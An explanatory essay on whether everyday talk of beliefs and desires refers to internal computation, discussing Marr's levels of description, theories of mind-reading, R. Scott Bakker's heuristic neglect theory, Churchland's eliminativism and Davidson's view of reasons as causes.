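# Can everyday talk of beliefs and reasons refer to internal computation?

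## What it means for mental-state talk to refer to internal computation

People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs, desires and intentions, and they can do this while knowing almost nothing about brains. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and they disagree about whether its words refer to anything that happens inside a head. The disagreement now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people readily apply the same words to them and researchers can inspect their internal processing.

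A woman about to leave her house looks out of the window, goes back to the hall and takes an umbrella. Her neighbour would explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the same movement without mentioning beliefs or wants. Light from a grey sky strikes the retina, and receptor cells turn it into electrical signals. These pass through the visual areas of the brain, where the response depends on connections altered by her past experience of weather. Activity spreads to areas that prepare movement, motor neurons fire, muscles contract, and her hand closes round the umbrella. Nobody can yet give this account in full, even for so simple an act, but it would describe the same event. The question is whether the neighbour's word "belief" refers to some part of what the neuroscientist describes.

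### The terms

The neighbour has made a mental-state attribution, a judgement that a particular person has a particular mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists this ability with two others, predicting what people will do and explaining it by their mental states. It adds that people also attribute mental states to animals and machines, as when they say that a dog wants a bone or that a chess program is thinking about its next move. Some writers use "folk psychology" for these abilities, some for a theory in the brain that might underlie them, and some for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people accept. The everyday practice is the safest place to begin because nobody doubts that it exists, whereas the theory in the brain is a hypothesis.

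Belief is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a state that relates a person to a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the proposition. One person may believe that it will rain, while another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will, and all three have attitudes toward the same proposition. The entry also uses the example of an umbrella to show that a belief does not produce action by itself. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet can hold the same belief about the rain and leave the umbrella at home.

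Many philosophers and cognitive scientists identify a belief by its functional role, the causes and effects that distinguish it from other states, whatever it is made of. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide this role into what typically brings the state about, what actions it typically leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. The woman's belief that it will rain might be brought about by the dark sky and the forecast, lead her to reach for the umbrella, and have her take rain for granted when she chooses her shoes. This role is defined without reference to neurons, so a machine might in principle have a state with the same role. In the past, only philosophers who cared about little besides dispositions to behave credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think language models challenge this pattern, because the models'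 internal representations may turn out to be complex enough to satisfy more demanding theories.

The neighbour judged quickly, using only the woman's glance at the sky and her hand on an umbrella. Signs like these are cues, which are readily available and enough to trigger a judgement. A heuristic is a problem-solving shortcut that goes from cues to an answer and ignores nearly everything else. It works only where the cues reliably go with the answer. On most mornings, people who look at the sky and reach for an umbrella do expect rain. But if the woman were returning the umbrella to her sister, the same cues would mislead the neighbour, and he couldn't tell from the cues alone.

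Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. A speaker can refer to something she knows little about, as when a patient talks about her appendix with no idea what it does. Reference can also fail, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini give the examples of "witch" and "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought combustion released. People used both words to explain real events, but neither referred to anything. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also caution against confusing the word "belief", or the concept, with the mental state itself. A careful study of how people use the word could leave open whether such a state exists and, if so, what it is like.

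### Levels of description

Internal computation means the processing inside a brain or an artificial network that turns inputs into behaviour, described in terms of its parts and how they act on one another. The kind of description matters because there can be several ways to describe a working system, each leaving out most of what the others include.

In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1976) proposed four nearly independent levels of description for the nervous system: the computation, the algorithm that performs it, the commitment of that algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he reduced these to three: what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the material that carries them out. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, applies these three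 levels to a cash register. The machine computes addition, and the theory at that level is arithmetic (adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the items makes no difference). It follows the steps children learn at school, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying when a column comes to more than nine. The material is wires and transistors. A shopkeeper with a pencil gets the same totals using different material, and one with an abacus may also use different steps.

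The neighbour's explanation of the umbrella is near the top of this scheme. He has said what the woman believed, what she wanted, and what it made sense for her to do given both, but he has left out the steps, which could go in more than one way. Philosophers who agree that she has a representation of coming rain in her head still disagree about its format. Jerry Fodor took it to be something like a sentence in an inner language, while others think of a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains why the format matters. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas replacing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were until some further inference updates them. So if a new forecast moves the rain from noon to six, one sort of brain might revise the woman's whole picture of her afternoon in a single step, while another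 would have to work through the consequences, and "She believes it will rain" describes both equally well.

The word "computation" can mislead here because Marr's "computational" level is the most abstract of his levels and the furthest from mechanism. The dispute over whether everyday words refer to internal computation is mostly about the two levels below it, which concern the steps of the computation and the material that carries them out.

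### Three questions in one

Anyone who asks whether "she believes it will rain" refers to internal computation is asking at least three things:

- Does "belief" pick out a state inside her?
- Does the word carry information about how that state works?
- When she reports the belief, does the state itself cause the report?

Small changes to the umbrella case lead to different answers. Suppose first that the woman's brain contains a state that dark skies and forecasts produce, and that sends her back for the umbrella. Then "belief" plausibly refers to that state, though theories of reference differ on how much more reference requires. The neighbour uses the word competently but has no idea whether the state is a burst of activity in one region or a slight change across millions of connections. He is in roughly the same position with her belief as the patient is with her appendix. Anyone who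 understands the word knows something about what the state does, but can't learn from the word what steps are involved or what material carries them out.

Suppose the neighbour asks her why she has the umbrella, and she says, "I think it's going to rain." If the state that made her pick up the umbrella also produces this sentence, her answer is an introspective report, which is a report about one's own internal state that the state itself causes and that the speaker does not infer from outward evidence. But she may have been thinking about something else when she picked up the umbrella, and may answer by noticing it in her hand, glancing at the sky, and drawing the obvious conclusion. Her answer is still true, and "belief" still refers to the same state, but the state led to her report only by making her pick up the umbrella, and she learned about her own mind the way the neighbour did. Or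 perhaps she carries the umbrella every working day from habit, had not thought about the weather, and mentions rain only because he asked. In that case her answer is false, though "belief" may refer to something real in many other people, and in her on other days.

Finally, suppose that nothing in her brain has the role of this belief, because the processing that moves her hand is so spread out and tangled that no part or state of it corresponds specifically to the expectation of rain. Then either "belief" turns out to refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" did, or the neighbour's sentence was true because of something other than an inner state, such as the whole pattern of what she does and would do.

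In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story, retold in Stich and Ravenscroft's *What is folk psychology?* (1994), that shows how people could come to report inner states fluently without a special faculty to guarantee that they are right. Some imaginary ancestors have words only for public objects and their properties. A genius among them, Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent, and supposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with something like inner speech. His companions learn to apply this theory to one another and then to themselves, at first from the same behavioural evidence. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and Dick's behaviour bears it out, and frowns when it doesn't, until Dick can use the theory's terms to report his own thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour.

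Sellars did not offer this as history. Stich and Ravenscroft use it to show two ways in which such reports could be wrong. Dick's training may occasionally misfire, so that he reports a thought he is not having. Or Jones's theory may be completely wrong, in which case every report in its terms is false, however easily people make them. To catch a misfire, an investigator has to compare a particular report with the speaker's state at that moment. To show that Jones's theory is completely wrong, she would have to show that nothing in anyone's head fits his description, which is a much larger task. Evidence that people often misreport their reasons is, by itself, far from enough to show that.

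### How people read minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states mind-reading, or theory of mind. There are two main accounts of it.

On the theory account, people have an internal body of principles about how perception, belief, desire and action are related, and they reason from it. Stich and Ravenscroft give the example that a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. People readily agree with this principle but rarely have reason to state it. Most of the principles would have to be tacit, like the rules of grammar that speakers follow but cannot formulate. Much of the idea's appeal came from research with children. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 experiment, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When asked where Maxi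 will look, children up to about four typically choose the refrigerator, where the chocolate is, while children over five choose the cupboard. The standard reading is that the younger children understand poorly, if at all, that beliefs can be false, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory account notes that some researchers think they have the concept but have trouble with the task itself.

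Defenders of the simulation account think people don't need most of these principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a chess player who predicts her opponent's next move by imagining herself in the opponent's place. She feeds the opponent's beliefs and goals into her own decision-making and attributes the result to the opponent. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, describes a driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead and brakes before its brake lights come on, having in effect made the other driver's decision himself.

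Morton also thinks that people should not draw the contrast between simulation and theory too starkly. To simulate the man in front, the driver behind has to know that he can see the deer and may not know that she is following him. If she knows he hates deer more than he loves his car, she must include that too. Someone who reasons from a theory usually starts by assuming that other people share her beliefs, which is already a kind of simulation. Morton speculates that people combine a small core theory, their own thinking as a model of other people's, and a loose stock of know-how about when the model works.

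Neither account requires the mind-reader to know anything about neurons. On the simulation account, she doesn't even need a description of how people decide. Her prediction comes out right because her decision-making works like the other driver's, and she can know nothing about what they have in common. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that if folk psychology is a set of statements that guides people's mind-reading, it may be false, but if the guide is more like a recipe, it can work well or badly but can't be true or false.

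### Four positions

Everyone in the dispute can accept that the neighbour knows nothing about the woman's brain. They part over what follows from that.

On the neglect view, which the novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker has set out most fully, "she believes it will rain" comes from a cue-based heuristic that leaves out mechanism, so it cannot reveal what her mind is. On the inner-cause view, her belief is a real state in her head that helped cause her to take the umbrella, and the everyday word names that state whether or not anyone knows how it works. On the pattern view, she believes it will rain if she behaves, and is disposed to behave, like someone who expects rain, whatever produces the behaviour. On the practice view, when she tells the neighbour "because it's going to rain", she is mainly justifying her action and committing herself to a claim he can hold her to, not reporting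 a cause.

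## The view that mental-state talk is a shortcut that leaves mechanism out

The neglect view is largely the work of R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian author of dark fantasy novels (Stuff To Blow Your Mind, *Interview Interlude Playlist, Part 7*). He went to Vanderbilt University for a doctorate in philosophy, but he told Krašovec and Bauer in the interview *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, "I'm not an academic". He has published a few journal papers, of which "On Alien Philosophy" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2017) is the most relevant here. He works out most of the detail on his blog, Three Pound Brain, where he was still posting in April 2026. Few academic philosophers share his position, and much of the criticism he has answered came from other bloggers. That is no reason to think him wrong, but much of the theory has never been peer reviewed.

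In *The Last Magic Show* (2012), Bakker proposed the blind brain theory, which attributes some puzzling features of consciousness to how little of the brain's activity reaches awareness. He now treats it as part of heuristic neglect theory, a wider account that also covers how people understand each other. He uses "neglect" to mean that a process leaves information out and nothing signals the omission.

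### From complex brains to simple cues

"On Alien Philosophy" is a thought experiment about intelligent aliens whose brains evolved much as human brains did. Bakker thinks they would be as puzzled by their own minds as people are. He had tried the idea two years earlier on his blog, where he concluded, as Conscious Entities (2015) summed it up, that evolution would leave the aliens with the same problem as us. The aliens have had no Plato, no Descartes and no Christian doctrine of the soul, so if they would still be puzzled, the cause must be something that any evolved brain is likely to share.

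His argument has five steps:

1. A brain is too complex for anyone to follow its causes and effects in the course of ordinary life.
2. People predict one another anyway, using a small number of cues.
3. This works because the cues correlate with what is happening in the brain.
4. A brain is no easier to track from the inside, so people also know themselves by cues.
5. A tool that works without causal information can't show what produces behaviour.

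Few people would dispute the claim about complexity. *The Last Magic Show* opens with an estimate that the human brain performs some 38,000 trillion operations a second, and the claim would hold even if the true figure were a thousandth of that. The neighbour who sees the woman take her umbrella has only a moment to judge why, and no instruments for examining her brain. Bakker calls this limit the biocomplexity barrier. Our ancestors had to deal with each other long before anyone could study a brain, so evolution favoured ways of doing it that didn't require knowing how brains work.

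Bakker's example of a cue in *Eliminativist Interventions* (2019) is the human face. A smile reveals almost nothing about the brain that produces it, yet people draw striking conclusions from one, or even from an emoticon, about what someone will do next. They can do this because the person smiling and the person watching belong to the same species and had broadly similar upbringings, so a smile on a robot could mean anything. Cues can also fail when something goes wrong in a human brain. In a text on his short story *Crash Space* (2017), Bakker says that anyone who has been with a person in a psychotic episode knows what it is like when the usual signs are no longer reliable. These examples make it plausible that mind-reading relies on cues, but experiments are needed to show how much of it does.

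The step from other people to oneself is more contentious. Bakker's best evidence for it is a finding he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When patients rated the total pain of a medical procedure afterwards, their ratings depended on the average of the pain at its worst and the pain at the end, and the length of the procedure made no difference. In *From Scripture to Fantasy* (2017), a review essay, Bakker asks why anyone would expect philosophical reflection to reveal what experience really is if people can't keep track of how long they were in pain. He adds that Alzheimer's patients lose some kinds of knowledge about their own minds while keeping others, which suggests that this knowledge comes from a collection of specialised systems rather than a general capacity for introspection.

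Both findings are evidence that people don't have a complete and accurate view of their own minds. But the patients were judging a past experience from memory, and someone who does that badly can still say, truthfully and without inference, that they are in pain now. A gap in what someone can report also doesn't show that the rest of the report is guesswork. To show that all self-knowledge is based on cues, Bakker would need evidence about people's reports of their present states, which duration neglect doesn't provide.

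His second consideration is what he calls medial neglect. He tells his interviewers, Krašovec and Bauer, that as he talks to them his brain is doing an enormous number of things he isn't aware of, and that he doesn't even notice his tongue moving. He is almost wholly unaware of the process of talking because his attention is on what he is talking about. This seems right, and anyone can check it. It shows that people don't observe the mechanisms behind their thinking and speech. But this is compatible with the inner-cause view, since a belief could cause a sentence without the speaker observing how.

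The argument therefore depends on its last step. Suppose a sailor who has never heard of air pressure learns that a falling barometer needle usually means a storm. Studying the needle will never tell him what a storm is, and neither will a theory that storms are things that pull needles down. Bakker thinks philosophers who try to learn what minds are by reflecting on belief and desire are in much the same position. The comparison supports him on this point, but the needle falls because the pressure falls, and falling pressure is part of how storms form. A sailor who asked why his barometer worked would therefore start to find the cause. Bakker has given a good reason to think that a cue-based tool doesn't describe mechanism, but he would need a further argument to show that its words fail to refer to anything in the mechanism.

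### Source-sensitive and source-insensitive cognition

A driver who says her car hates cold mornings can predict quite well when it won't start, and so can a mechanic who has found the weak battery. Bakker (2018), in *Enlightenment How?*, would call the mechanic's thinking source-sensitive, because he predicts the car's behaviour from access to what produces it. The driver's thinking is source-insensitive, because she predicts the behaviour without that access. Bakker also calls these two kinds of thinking causal (or natural) and intentional cognition, respectively. "Intentional" in philosophy describes states that are about something, as a belief can be about the rain, and not necessarily things done on purpose.

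The mechanic can say what would happen if the battery were new or the morning were warm, and he could work on a car he has never seen. The driver can't, because her rule works only for her car in her climate. Bakker calls source-insensitive cognition shallow for this reason. He thinks each such tool has a "problem ecology", the range of circumstances in which its cues are reliable. Folk psychology has a wide one because people are alike and have lived together for a long time.

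This view would not be very controversial if Bakker meant only that there are two useful ways to describe a person. Many philosophers say so, and Marr's levels of description seem to leave room for both. Bakker discusses the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's version of this position, which uses the example of a man hunting lizards for his collection. The man thinks about the lizard and pays no attention to how he moves his arm. Gallagher concludes that questions about free choice apply to the hunt and not to the physiology of the arm, because a free choice takes longer than the 150 to 350 milliseconds covered by laboratory studies of movement, and because it applies to actions such as catching a lizard, which aren't just bodily motions.

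Bakker agrees that the hunter ignores his physiology and that talk of choice works only because he can ignore it, but he denies that this puts the hunt beyond causal explanation. People bring biology into their judgements of whole actions all the time, as when a teacher learns that a restless child has ADHD, or when the hunter behaves strangely and his friends suspect sunstroke. So causal talk applies to everyday life as well as to events lasting milliseconds, and it also applies to the practice of talking about choices, which is something brains do. But nobody can explain how a neuron works by citing what it has decided. Bakker therefore treats Gallagher's two levels as two tools, of which causal explanation applies far more widely.

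The argument is effective against anyone who wants to keep neuroscience entirely out of the study of human action. It is less effective against someone who thinks the hunter's decision is a physical event in his brain with a causal history, and that "he decided to catch it" is a short, accurate way to refer to that event. Such a person already accepts that both descriptions apply to the same thing.

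### What Bakker concedes

The two kinds of cognition can be combined, as they already are when biomedical facts enter into judgements of responsibility, and Bakker doesn't deny this. In a January 2018 post on Three Pound Brain, he says that to know what a mechanism is for is to know what it will do without knowing how it works. Someone can know that the heart is for pumping blood while leaving out nearly all of its biology. Nothing physiologists have learned about heart muscle conflicts with that knowledge, and the details can be added later. Bakker therefore treats talk of functions as a shortcut that leaves out how the mechanism works but is still compatible with causal explanation.

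Bakker says that intentional cognition more generally lacks this compatibility, but the concession is awkward for him. If a belief is identified by its functional role, as many philosophers think, "she believes it will rain" resembles "the heart pumps blood" more than "the car hates cold mornings", and neuroscientists might one day fill in the details. Bakker would have to show that belief-talk contains something beyond the functional role that no mechanism could supply. The most likely candidates are that a belief is about something and that it can be true or false, but he and his opponents already disagree about whether a mechanism could supply these.

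Bakker thinks people can learn how their minds work. Our ancestors had no way of finding out, and untrained people today can't tell by reflection which of the two kinds of cognition they are using. But scientists can study brains from the outside, and Bakker expects them to get much better at it. He told Krašovec and Bauer that the blind brain theory is empirical and that neuroscience will settle it. The theory would be wrong if scientists found that people have detailed and general access to their own cognitive processes.

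### Crash space

Bakker thinks growing knowledge is bad for folk psychology because science and technology keep changing the circumstances its cues depend on. He calls the result crash space, a domain where people's usual tools seem to fit the problem but can't solve it.

Bakker's main example is the dispute over free will. People ordinarily explain an act by saying that someone chose it, and they stop saying so if they learn of an unusual cause such as a head injury. This was sensible for most of human history, because such causes were rare or at least rarely known. But a scientist can ask for the causes of any act. If every act has causes, and causes rule out choice, then nobody ever chooses anything. In Bakker's simplified map of the debate, determinists accept this conclusion, libertarians about free will reply that choices lie outside the causal order, and compatibilists reply that choices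 belong to it in some special way. Bakker argues in "If Free-Will were a Heuristic…", a post of December 2019, that we would expect this debate if talk of choice were a heuristic that works only when the causes are unknown.

Bakker extends the point to a kind of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A man can't decide between a cat and a dog. While he sleeps, his wife, a neuroscientist who hates cats, puts a device in his brain that only stops him from choosing a cat. He picks a dog for his own reasons, so the device never has to act. Many people feel that he chose freely although he couldn't have chosen otherwise. Bakker suggests this is because the story gives a cause for only one of the two options, so nothing interferes with the ordinary way of talking about the other.

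Bakker's diagnosis is ingenious. He admits that it will seem to beg the question to nearly everyone it applies to, and he asks readers to judge it by how much it explains. It does fairly well by that standard. But he already knew the shape of the free-will debate when he derived it from his theory, and a theory deserves less credit for explaining known facts than for making a prediction that could have failed.

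Bakker's practical examples come from schools and courts. Teachers once readily called some pupils lazy. As psychologists identify more learning disabilities, the same conduct begins to look like a malfunction, and it is no longer clear when a teacher may criticise a pupil's character. A man who kills during a partial awakening from sleep may now go free, but two centuries ago he would have faced the full penalty. Bakker cites Nita Farahany's finding that the number of American judicial opinions mentioning neuroscientific evidence more than doubled between 2005 and 2012, and that such evidence was associated with less punitive outcomes. He also cites research in which prisoners with lower activity in the anterior cingulate, a brain region, were about twice as likely to reoffend. So a defect that lessens a man's guilt at trial could also keep him in prison longer, because it makes him more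 dangerous.

The cases are real, but they don't all support the theory. The obvious reason to excuse the sleepwalker is that he didn't know what he was doing and didn't mean to kill anyone, and that reason appeals to belief and intention. A scan of an ordinary murderer's brain would also reveal causes, but no court would release him on that basis. A cause seems to excuse people when it prevents them from acting on their beliefs and intentions, which means that we use folk psychology to decide which causes excuse. In the prisoner's case, blame and public safety are different concerns, and they sometimes support opposite decisions. Bakker's interpretation would be much stronger with evidence that causal information by itself weakens mental-state attribution, even when the cause leaves a person's knowledge and intentions intact.

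Anyone who knows which cues people respond to can exploit crash space by supplying those cues on purpose. Bakker calls this turning crash space into cheat space. His example in *Enlightenment How?* is social media, where companies design what users see to hold their attention. In April 2026 he applied the idea to police interrogation. About a quarter of the people freed by the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to overturn wrongful convictions, had confessed to the crime. Bakker thinks anybody might confess falsely under treatment such as a threat to charge the suspect's wife, whereas the usual explanation is that those who confess are unusually vulnerable.

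### A tool with limits, where Churchland saw a false theory

Bakker calls his position ecological eliminativism. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs, desires and similar states don't exist, or at least will have no place in a finished science of the mind. Its best-known statement is Paul Churchland's "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1981).

Churchland took folk psychology to be a theory, with laws that connect beliefs, desires and actions, and he thought it did badly by the standards he would apply to any other theory. He argued that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, learning, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also argued that it has scarcely changed since the ancient Greeks, while other theories have been transformed or abandoned, and that it doesn't fit with what biologists and physicists say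 about human beings. He concluded that it is probably false at its foundations and that a mature neuroscience would displace it, as later chemistry displaced the theory of phlogiston.

Critics can reply that folk psychology works. Two people arrange to meet at a station on Thursday, and both turn up. Nobody could have predicted this from what is known about their neurons, and a radically false theory should not be so useful. But Bakker's account also implies that folk psychology should work very well wherever the cues are reliable. He sees it as a tool for getting along with other people, so he doesn't expect it to explain sleep or memory. If he is right, Churchland's list of failures shows only that Churchland expected folk psychology to explain things outside its purpose.

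Churchland argued that ordinary people's understanding of each other had stagnated. But nobody expects a good heuristic to make progress, and Bakker makes this criticism of philosophers instead. He tells Krašovec and Bauer that philosophers still debate the questions Aristotle raised in *On the Soul* because they have spent more than two thousand years using a practical tool for theoretical work. The debate may also have lasted because the questions are hard, or because philosophers handed the questions they settled over to the sciences, as often happens.

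Bakker thinks people can keep saying that someone believes it will rain, and that doing so will still help them predict her behavior, but that it is a mistake to look inside her for a state that is about rain. He sees folk psychology roughly as a recipe, which, as Stich and Ravenscroft observed, can work without being true. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* gives his position some academic support by arguing that philosophers should take seriously the flat denial that thoughts are about anything. But Bakker's case for that denial has a gap that Churchland's lacks. Churchland can argue that folk psychology is a false theory, and that the central terms of a sufficiently false theory usually refer to nothing. Bakker's claim that folk psychology is a useful tool leaves open whether its terms refer, and someone might suspect that it works because they do.

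### Whether the view undermines itself

Bakker writes that intentional and normative talk is how "our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity", a claim that Footnotes2Plato's *Unnecessary mechanism a reply to R. Scott Bakker* (2013) quotes and attacks. To mischaracterise something is to represent it wrongly, which nothing in the brain can do if nothing in the brain represents anything. The theory's basic terms raise the same difficulty, because a cue is for something, information is about something, a problem exists for somebody with a goal, and to neglect a fact is to fail to take it into account. The post also cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who found scientists interesting when their purpose was to prove that they had no purposes. A later post on Footnotes2Plato (2014) calls the eliminativist's position a performative contradiction, meaning that nobody can assert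 it without relying on what it denies.

Churchland had already answered this objection in 1981 with a parody. In it, a vitalist's opponent denies that living things contain a vital spirit. She replies that if he is right, he has no vital spirit himself, so he is dead and his words are meaningless. Her reply is absurd because it assumes her own theory of what it is to be alive. In the same way, a critic who says that Bakker can't make a claim without having beliefs assumes that making a claim requires beliefs as the critic understands them, which is what he and Bakker disagree about.

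The parody shows that the objection can't succeed so easily. But while an opponent of vital spirit can now point to biochemistry when asked what life is, Bakker still has to say what his own words mean without relying on the notions he rejects. He tells Krašovec and Bauer that by intentional cognition he means "something purely mechanical", namely certain inherited brain systems that respond to small pieces of information in the surroundings.

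Bakker extends this approach to truth by proposing that truthful and deceitful speech both work by changing the hearer's brain, and that they differ in whether the speaker and hearer end up with the same physical orientation to their surroundings. In his example, a man tells his friend that there is a tiger in the bushes. If there is one, the change in the friend's brain leaves both men disposed to act in similar ways around the bushes, and they can plan a hunt without mentioning the tiger again. If there is no tiger and the man is lying to keep his friend away from buried treasure, the friend's brain still changes, but the two men are then disposed to act differently near the bushes.

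Several of the disputed words can be explained this way, without assuming a mind. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because their number varies with it. A cue can be an event that reliably accompanies some condition and triggers a response in an animal. Duration neglect is simpler still, since it means only that the length of a procedure had no effect on how patients rated their pain. So the cue-based account of mind-reading, taken by itself, doesn't refute itself.

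Words such as "misapplied", "illusion" and "mischaracterise" are harder for Bakker to account for, because they imply a standard that something has failed to meet. The tiger story has the same weakness. If both men wrongly think there is a tiger, they share an orientation, but their belief is false. Bakker would need to add that their orientation doesn't match the bushes, and then explain what matching is. He could most naturally appeal to evolution and say that a response is misapplied when it occurs outside the conditions in which it helped our ancestors to survive. But philosophers such as Ruth Millikan have also used evolution to explain how a brain state can be about something and can be wrong. If Bakker accepts their explanation, he accepts that representation is part of nature, and if he doesn't, he needs another account of what an illusion is.

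Eliminativists about ordinary objects face a similar difficulty. *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* (2021) concerns philosophers who deny that things like tables and dogs exist, and who argue that people believe in them only because evolution made the belief useful. Their argument relies on evolutionary theory, which is hard to state without mentioning organisms, and organisms are ordinary objects. Bakker has less of a problem, since biologists can describe selection without attributing beliefs to anything. But he goes beyond what biologists say when he describes evolved systems as solving problems and leaping to conclusions, and he can't just assume that restating these descriptions in mechanical terms would preserve everything his argument needs.

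Another objection of this kind concerns Bakker's faith in science. Ben Cain, who writes the philosophy blog Rants Within the Undead God (2013), considers two claims of the blind brain theory scientific: that all cognition is heuristic, and that knowledge of oneself is continuous with knowledge of everything else. He considers the rest philosophy. In *Mechanists and Transcendentalists, Kant we all just get along?* (2013), he argues that if only science gives reliable knowledge, that statement is itself unreliable, because no scientist has established it. Bakker answers that philosophers sometimes say true things but have no dependable way to tell which ones are true. This is consistent, but it means he can't dependably tell whether his own philosophical conclusions are true until experiments have tested them.

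### Whether a tool's origin limits its use

Even if folk psychology evolved for managing social life, it could still help us find out what minds are. The parts of the brain that recognise letters evolved long before writing, yet they do it very well. Mathematics and physics are even further from anything that helped people survive on the savannah. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new use an exaptation, and Bakker himself describes philosophy as an exaptation and a cultural achievement in *From Scripture to Fantasy*.

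He therefore can't base his case on origins, and in his more careful statements he bases it on information instead. Someone who reflects on her own mind is reusing whatever information her brain makes available to her, and she can't sense whether it is enough. Putting that information to a new use may reveal things nobody had noticed before, but it can't supply what was missing, just as studying a photograph for a new purpose can't show what was behind the camera.

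This criticism is strong against unaided reflection but weaker against investigators who combine people's judgements with other information. In the 1850s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked people to match colours by mixing three others in different proportions. Their judgements contained no information about the eye, and they could have made them without knowing that they had retinas. But the pattern in the matches supported Thomas Young's idea, put forward half a century earlier, that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. In the 1960s researchers measured the light that individual cone cells absorb and found three kinds of cone.

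Bakker could answer that Maxwell made his discovery through causal reasoning and careful measurement, and that no one would have made it by contemplating the look of red. That is true, and it fits his concession that the two kinds of cognition can work together. But it also limits what the last step of his argument can establish. Mental-state talk may be unable to show on its own what produces behaviour, but investigators could still use it to decide what to look for, as they used the colour matches. It would then matter a great deal whether they found anything inside that did what people say beliefs do.

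## The view that beliefs and desires are internal causes

Defenders of the inner-cause view can accept nearly everything Bakker says about how little people know about brains and still hold that everyday words name the inner states that produce behaviour. Their case comes mostly from three philosophers. Donald Davidson argued that a reason must be a cause if it is to explain an action. Jerry Fodor added that folk psychology predicts too well for its beliefs and desires to be fictions. David Lewis worked out how a word could name an inner state that nobody had examined.

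### Davidson's challenge

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not giving the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to end that consensus with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

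According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim. Davidson calls the attitude and belief together the primary reason. It explains an action only under some descriptions. For example, a man who flips a switch turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are the same action, but his wish for light explains why he turned on the light, not why he alerted the prowler.

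Suppose the woman with the umbrella has two primary reasons for taking it. She expects rain and wants to stay dry. She also wants to return the umbrella to her sister, who owns it and is meeting her for lunch. Either reason would make sense of her action, but perhaps she took the umbrella only to return it. If so, the neighbour who says "she took it because she thinks it's going to rain" is wrong, although she does think so and she did take it. He may be right about which beliefs and desires she has and what they would justify, so his mistake must be about something else. Davidson concludes that one reason caused the action and the other didn't. He challenges anyone who disagrees to explain what else "because" could mean here.

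The same question comes up in history. Stich and Ravenscroft ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. A historian who proved that Lincoln had both reasons would still not have shown which one led him to sign.

Davidson's opponents replied that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects beliefs and desires with actions. He agreed that there is no such law but denied that this keeps beliefs and desires from being causes. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, even if he can't state a law about which blows break which windows. Davidson also imagines that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about page numbers, and the precise laws wouldn't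 be about hurricanes or catastrophes either. The laws that connect a belief with an action might likewise be neurological or chemical. So a speaker can correctly pick out a cause without describing how it works, a possibility that Bakker's argument left open.

Davidson's challenge does not establish that beliefs are inner causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, distinguishes two senses of "cause": an action depends on a belief if it would not have happened without the belief, and a belief produces an action if it is part of the mechanism that brings the action about. Followers of Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described beliefs as broad patterns of disposition, accept that actions depend on beliefs but see no need for beliefs to produce them. Curry gives the example of Patrick, who believes that a bottled meal replacement is both filling and delicious, and who goes to the fridge for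 one because it is filling. Curry says that Patrick's belief that the drink is filling explains the action, and his belief that it is delicious doesn't, because he is walking to the fridge hungrily and not gluttonously.

But then something has to make it true that Patrick walked because he was hungry. A Rylean might say that he would have stayed on the couch if he had just eaten. The umbrella case shows why this kind of answer may not be enough. Suppose the woman took the umbrella for her sister's sake, but if she had forgotten about lunch, she would have gone back for it anyway because of the dark sky. She would have taken it even without the first reason, yet that was the reason she acted on. This is easy to understand if one process in her ran to its end and the other never started. A Rylean could look for a finer difference in her dispositions, such as whether she would have asked to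 keep the umbrella in a downpour, but it isn't obvious that there has to be one.

Curry also complains that psychologists cite Davidson as if he had shown that ordinary people think of beliefs as producing behaviour. No experiment has shown this, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. When Tania Lombrozo asked people to judge the causes of an outcome that depended on two agents acting deliberately, they rated both agents about equally, even though only one had a direct physical connection to the outcome. The complaint about the psychologists is fair, but it matters less to the question of what beliefs are, since people talked about water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

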